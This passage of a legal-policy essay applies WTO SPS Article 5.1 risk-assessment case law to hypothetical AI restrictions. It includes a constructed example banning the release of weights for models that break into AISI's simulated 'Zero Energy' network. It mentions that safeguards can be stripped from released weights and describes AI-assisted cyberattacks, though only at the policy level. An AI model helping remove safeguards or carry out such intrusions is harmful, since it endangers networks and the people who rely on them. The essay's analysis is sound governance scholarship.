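The average of that range is one in two million, which would mean about three infections a year if every diseased apple ended up near a susceptible plant. Most apples would not, so the actual number would be lower, but the estimate depends heavily on the top of the range. Officials used the same range for events they considered "negligible", and the panel found that this choice was not objective and coherent.

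Australia argued on appeal that such intermediate judgements need only fall within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. New Zealand replied that nobody would then check the link between the evidence and the conclusions. The WTO's Appellate Body sided with New Zealand in its Australia–Apples report (2010). It held that a panel should ask only whether the underlying science is legitimate, but may examine the government's reasoning more closely (paragraphs 215 to 231). An official's expert judgement is part of that reasoning. Officials may use it where data are limited, but they must document how they reached it and base it on the available evidence.

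The panel had found that Australia's risk assessment used unsupported estimates for four of the eight steps by which diseased apples might be imported, exaggerated the consequences, and had flaws in its method. Australia argued that the panel should have asked whether each fault was serious enough to matter. The Appellate Body ruled against Australia, holding that the panel could consider the faults together.

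### The sandeel award

A tribunal outside the WTO interpreted similar words in April 2025. The United Kingdom had closed English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to fishing for sandeel, a small fish that many seabirds eat. The EU challenged the closure under their Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which requires fisheries measures to be based on the "best available scientific advice". The UK cited Australia–Salmon among other authorities, and one of the three arbitrators, David Unterhalter, had presided over the 2008 Hormones appeal.

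The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025) records that both sides agreed "based on" requires a rational or objective relationship between the measure and the advice, and does not mean "conform to". The tribunal applied that test. It also said that it could not give its own scientific advice, but could check that the advice was objective, transparent, evidence-based and methodologically rigorous.

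The EU challenged a computer model that predicted a 7 percent increase in seabird biomass in about ten years if the UK closed all its North Sea waters. The tribunal agreed that some of the data were deficient and that the figure was probably too high. It still accepted the advice as the best the UK could reasonably have obtained, noting that the model was only one part of the advice and that critics can always find flaws in such models. It found a rational relationship between the advice and the closure.

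This was more forgiving than Australia–Apples, where the analysis failed because of its accumulated flaws. But the treaty's wording would probably make it harder to rely on minority opinion. A government that must use the "best available" advice has to defend its choice if better advice exists, whereas under Article 5.1 respectable advice may be enough.

The UK still lost in part. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), the tribunal ruled that the UK failed to have regard to proportionality when it closed English waters, but upheld the Scottish closure. The UK government maintains that it does not have to reverse the English closure, though it has promised to come into compliance.

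### Protectionism and second-guessing

The main defence of Article 5.1 is that it makes disguised protectionism harder. Governments seldom admit that they want to shield their farmers, and a tribunal cannot easily prove that motive, but it can check whether the evidence supports a ban. In the Hormones case the Appellate Body described risk assessment as essential to the agreement's balance between promoting trade and protecting health (paragraph 177).

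Australia's apple rules are a good example for the defenders. Australia grows apples itself. Its 2006 analysis took more than six years, but after the ruling, Schropp notes, officials produced a new draft in less than six months. They concluded that New Zealand's standard commercial practices already met Australia's level of protection and that no additional quarantine measures were needed. Australia had a strong incentive to comply after losing, but it is still hard to believe that all 16 disputed requirements had been necessary.

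In the Hormones case, the Appellate Body rejected the panel's inference that the EC had really meant to protect its beef producers, but still found that the ban broke Article 5.1. The rule can therefore prohibit sincere measures as well as protectionist ones. Its defenders can answer that an unsupported ban costs exporters just as much when the motive is sincere, and that a test of motives would be easier to evade.

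The opposing complaint is that judges end up making choices that belong to elected governments. In 2008 the EC accused the panel of acting as a "jury on the correct science", and the Appellate Body largely agreed. Schropp, an economist at the law firm Sidley Austin, thinks the Appellate Body's approach in Australia–Apples still gives panels too little guidance. Schropp argues that assessors have to make subjective trade-offs when facts are uncertain, and that some of these should be off limits to outside review. Australian officials, for example, almost certainly had no research to draw on when they had to estimate how likely a diseased apple was to end up near each of four groups of host plants after passing through five kinds of handlers and users.

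The Appellate Body answered that a panel asks officials to explain their judgement and does not replace it with its own. Without an explanation, a government could reach any result it liked by choosing suitable numbers. The panel had also found that Australian officials used their own judgement where evidence was available. Schropp's argument is persuasive for estimates that have no evidence behind them, because an explanation can add little there, but it does not excuse ignoring evidence that exists.

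A government's freedom to choose its level of protection does not remove the difficulty, because assessors also make value judgements. When the data cannot show whether a hormone has a safe dose, deciding whether to assume one is partly a choice about which mistake would be worse. The 2008 test seems to leave that choice to the government if reputable scientists share its assumption, while Australia–Apples requires the government to explain its reasoning. It remains unsettled whether "we would rather be wrong on the side of caution" is a good enough explanation. The Appellate Body made no finding on the oestradiol ban, and in the apples appeal neither side asked it to rule on the quality of the underlying science.

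## Applying the rule to AI restrictions

Applying Article 5.1 to AI remains an analogy, because nobody appears to have published a developed proposal to make governments justify AI restrictions with an SPS-style risk assessment. Some authors have borrowed parts of the SPS case law, and others have examined whether AI restrictions comply with other WTO agreements.

### Who has used WTO law for AI

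Ciuriak and Rodionova's *Trading AI* (2021) comes closest to applying the rule to AI restrictions. They note that the trading system already has experience with risks from new technologies, including the use of scientific evidence and the precautionary principle. They expect AI to be "commensurately tougher" than food and plant health because it affects a much broader range of interests. In their published chapter, *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they briefly describe the SPS rules on consistency and provisional measures, but as preparation for disputes over AI rather than as a template for AI laws.

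Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. As a fallback, they argue that the precautionary principle helps a state defend its AI safety measures against trade claims. They support this with case law on minority opinion, quoting the Hormones report and the later EC–Asbestos case, in which the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" (paragraph 178).

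EC–Asbestos is weaker support than the quotation suggests. France had banned asbestos, and Canada, which exported the chrysotile variety, challenged the ban. The Appellate Body upheld it in 2001 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which excuses measures necessary to protect human life or health. All four of the panel's scientific experts agreed that chrysotile was dangerous, so France was not relying on a minority view, and the Appellate Body never had to decide how far a government can go when most experts disagree with it. The GATT also has no equivalent of Article 5.1. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the Appellate Body refused in Hormones to let the precautionary principle override the text of the SPS Agreement.

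Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a measure that would need a defence of this kind. An international organization would certify countries whose AI oversight met agreed standards, and members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues defend the bans under the GATT and the WTO agreements on services and technical barriers, citing the SPS Agreement only in a footnote. They apply a necessity test that considers how important the interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They think the bans would probably pass this test if they were effective and followed international standards.

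The proposal's bans on goods from uncertified countries would be harder to justify under a rule like Article 5.1. If a factory in one of those countries uses an ordinary AI scheduling tool to make chairs, the chairs are no more dangerous than any others. Using market access to press countries into joining the regime may be good policy, but a risk assessment of the banned goods cannot justify it.

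Other work covers related agreements. Chander's *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) applies the WTO agreements to two hypothetical AI cases, and da Fonseca Azevedo's *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (2024) focuses on the TBT Agreement.

### A constructed example: banning the release of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Suppose a country bans publishing or supplying the weights of any model that passes a cyberattack test. A foreign developer wants to release such a model there, and the developer's government complains under an imaginary AI agreement worded like the SPS Agreement. The ban and the dispute are hypothetical, but the test and the evidence about attacks are real.

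The test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The country's ban applies to any model that breaks in on at least six of twelve attempts.

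AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results do not describe the versions the public can use. But this is the right way to test when considering a ban on releasing weights, because attackers could remove the safeguards themselves. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success as $168. It also reports that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months and that the NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open models during 2027.

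The government can easily identify the harm it wants to prevent, which is intrusion into computer networks and the theft and disruption that follow. To assess the consequences, it could start with past attacks. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2020 ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital that delayed emergency care and led to the first suspected death from a non-state cyberattack.

Likelihood is harder to assess. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's November 24 finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

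This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it does little to support the ban. The open models in those attacks were probably too weak to pass Zero Energy, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. If so, the ban would not have covered them. The EC had the same problem with its general cancer studies in Hormones. The government needs evidence on how much more damage attackers could do with a model that passes.

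AISI's result is closer to what the government needs, but no security team was defending the simulated network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. However, it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. Under Australia–Salmon, "possible" would not satisfy the likelihood requirement for pests and diseases, but "likely" might if officials explained how they had reached that conclusion.

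The government must also compare the measures it might take. Suppose that attackers make 10,000 serious attempts a year on the country's organizations. These figures are invented:

| Measure | Attempts that succeed | Intrusions a year |
|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 20% | 2,000 |
| Ban on releasing weights | 12% | 1,200 |
| Compulsory security rules | 2% | 200 |
| Both | 1.2% | 120 |

The ban prevents 800 intrusions a year, so an assessment with these results would reasonably support it and establish the rational relationship. Officials would have to show where the 12 percent came from. They would also have to account for attackers abroad. Australia could keep a fish disease out by stopping fish at the border, but an attacker can download the weights in another country and attack from there. If the developer publishes the model anywhere, the success rate probably returns to nearly 20 percent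 and the assessment no longer supports the ban. The ban makes much more sense if the developer's own country adopts it too.

Whether a milder measure is enough depends on the country's target. If the country accepts up to 250 intrusions a year, security rules alone are enough and the ban is more restrictive than required. If it accepts only 150, it needs both the rules and the ban. A government could set the lower target to justify its ban, but it would have to explain why it tolerated similar harm elsewhere, for example from illegally resold access to equally capable models.

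The complaining government would rely heavily on the NCSC's statement about good security practice. The restricting country could reply that many organizations do not follow it, and after Hormones, an assessor may take such lapses into account. In EC–Asbestos, Canada argued that France could have required workers to handle asbestos safely instead of banning it. The Appellate Body rejected this "controlled use" as an alternative because nobody had shown that it would achieve the protection France wanted. The restricting country could make the same argument about small firms that do not install security updates. But it would need data on how many firms keep their systems secure, because the EC lost its argument about misuse in Hormones for not having studied real farms.

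The complainant could also suggest delaying the release for six months while defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses. The NCSC has judged that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for defence as well as attack, so a permanent ban would also hinder defenders. A delay restricts trade less, but the complainant would defeat the ban only by showing that a delay met the same target.

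The ban would probably fail on the public evidence of December 2026, because nobody has published a comparison of the measures like the one in the table. A provisional ban would be easier to defend, because there is evidence about what the models can do but too little about how much harm they would add in live networks. The government could collect the missing evidence and set a date for review, as Article 5.7 would require.

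### Extinction risk and the minority scientist

Unlike cyberattacks, human extinction caused by AI has no past cases to use as evidence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk is above 10 percent within a decade. A government might rely on that estimate to stop companies from training more powerful models.

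Several parts of the case law would help a government defend an AI restriction. Article 5.1 sets no minimum size of risk, and Hubinger's figure is at least 100,000 times Lucier's one in a million, although the two cover different periods. Hubinger works in the field and could plausibly count as a "qualified and respected" source. Extinction is also clearly a life-threatening risk, and the Appellate Body was most willing to let governments follow a minority scientific view when the risk was life-threatening.

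The opposing evidence is also weaker than the residue studies that outweighed Lucier's opinion, because no comparable body of research shows that future AI systems will be safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes AISI's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Hubinger is also not alone. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

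However, the estimate itself is a poor basis for a measure. Like Lucier's, it does not come from a study of the specific risk, and a survey would only add opinions. Under Australia–Apples, a government that relies on expert judgement must document how the expert reached it. The estimate also covers AI in general, much as the EC's monographs covered hormones in general. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so that opinion would count against a government that wanted to ban a model already on sale.

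Opponents would add that the risk is only the "theoretical uncertainty" that Article 5.1 excludes. In the debate over a California AI safety bill, the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, dismissed such threats as "speculative fiction". This objection goes too far. Theoretical uncertainty is the doubt that remains because science can never prove anything safe, and a 10 percent estimate is much more than that. But a government still has to show that the risk is ascertainable.

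The government would do better to write an assessment that traces the steps from a particular kind of model to a loss of human control, gives the evidence for each step, and states clearly where officials used judgement. The 2008 Hormones ruling would then protect the government if respected scientists considered the underlying science legitimate, even if most of them disagreed with it. The assessment could cite Hubinger's opinion as support, but that opinion would not be enough without the assessment.

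### Three rules compared

Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose AI models to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the article does not expressly require an evaluation for this, only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The text therefore requires less evidence for the strongest measures than for measures to reduce a risk, although EU judges might demand more under the general principle of proportionality. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

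On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not require the department to publish a risk assessment before it issues such an order. It also exempts the department's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The order may have been justified, but Anthropic had no ordinary way to get a court to rule on whether the evidence supported it.

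The AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, would demand much more of a government than Article 5.1 does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would decide before the government could act, whereas a WTO panel reviews a measure that is usually already in force. Imminence only strengthens a government's case under Article 5.1, but the bill would make it a condition of acting. A government that fully accepted Hubinger's estimate might still lose, because a danger spread over ten years is hard to call imminent.

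### Objections to using the rule for AI

The SPS rules allow an assessor to express likelihood in words, so risk assessment could work for AI even though officials cannot count AI disasters as they count diseased fish. Australia's apple analysis shows that unsupported numbers are worse than an honest verbal judgement. Evidence about misuse is also arriving quickly. On November 3, 2026, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The lack of disasters to count is a much stronger objection for extinction, because frequency data would come too late to be of use. An assessor can test only some of the steps that might lead to it.

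Speed is a bigger problem. Australia took more than six years over its apple analysis. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The NCSC now says that an organization's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. A government could cope by assessing a class of models defined by a test, as in the constructed example, instead of each model, but it would have to keep revising the test. Scholefield and colleagues describe one treaty proposal that includes a review of its threshold at least once a year, and report that other researchers favour revision as often as every couple of months. The 2008 Hormones ruling also helps, because it lets a government return to provisional measures when new findings undermine an earlier assessment.

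Developers hold much of the evidence that an assessor needs, just as the EC's opponents did with the hormone MGA. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* predicts that trade secrets in algorithms and training data will cause similar friction. Druzin and colleagues would make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them, though they concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. Their proposal also assumes that developers can prove this. If evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe, a strict version would ban every advanced model. A duty to hand over test results and give government evaluators access would solve most of the problem with less burden. If a developer refused, the government could treat the evidence as insufficient and restrict the model provisionally.

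There is also no neutral tribunal to apply the rule. The WTO cannot complete appeals, and governments would often describe AI restrictions as national security measures. Trager and colleagues point to WTO security exceptions that cover action a state "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, and *Trading Artificial Intelligence* warns that national security could be a "conversation killer" in trade talks about AI. Domestic courts could review a government's reasoning without deciding the science themselves, and two countries could agree to arbitrate, as the EU and the UK did over sandeel. Neither would help a foreign developer much if judges deferred to the government whenever it mentioned security. If the government had to publish its assessment, other governments and scientists could still find its weaknesses.

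The hardest objection to answer is that a rule modeled on Article 5.1 would require a risk assessment from a country that bans a dangerous AI model but not from one that allows it. Placing the burden only on restrictions makes sense in a trade agreement, whose purpose is to keep markets open, but less sense as a general rule for a technology that might cause irreversible harm.

Some people would defend the imbalance. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus that it threatens human existence. This is a reason to count a model's benefits before restricting it, but a government should still look at the risks of permitting it. Article 5.1 also gives McGinnis's argument little support, because it does not require a government to weigh a product's benefits against risks to human health.

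A duty to assess risks before permitting an activity would have to come from other law. Druzin and colleagues cite *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania for failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. A legislature could also write the duty into an AI statute by requiring an assessment before anyone releases a model above a stated level of capability. The government would then need evidence to permit a release as well as to restrict one. The legislature would still have to decide what happens when the evidence supports neither decision.
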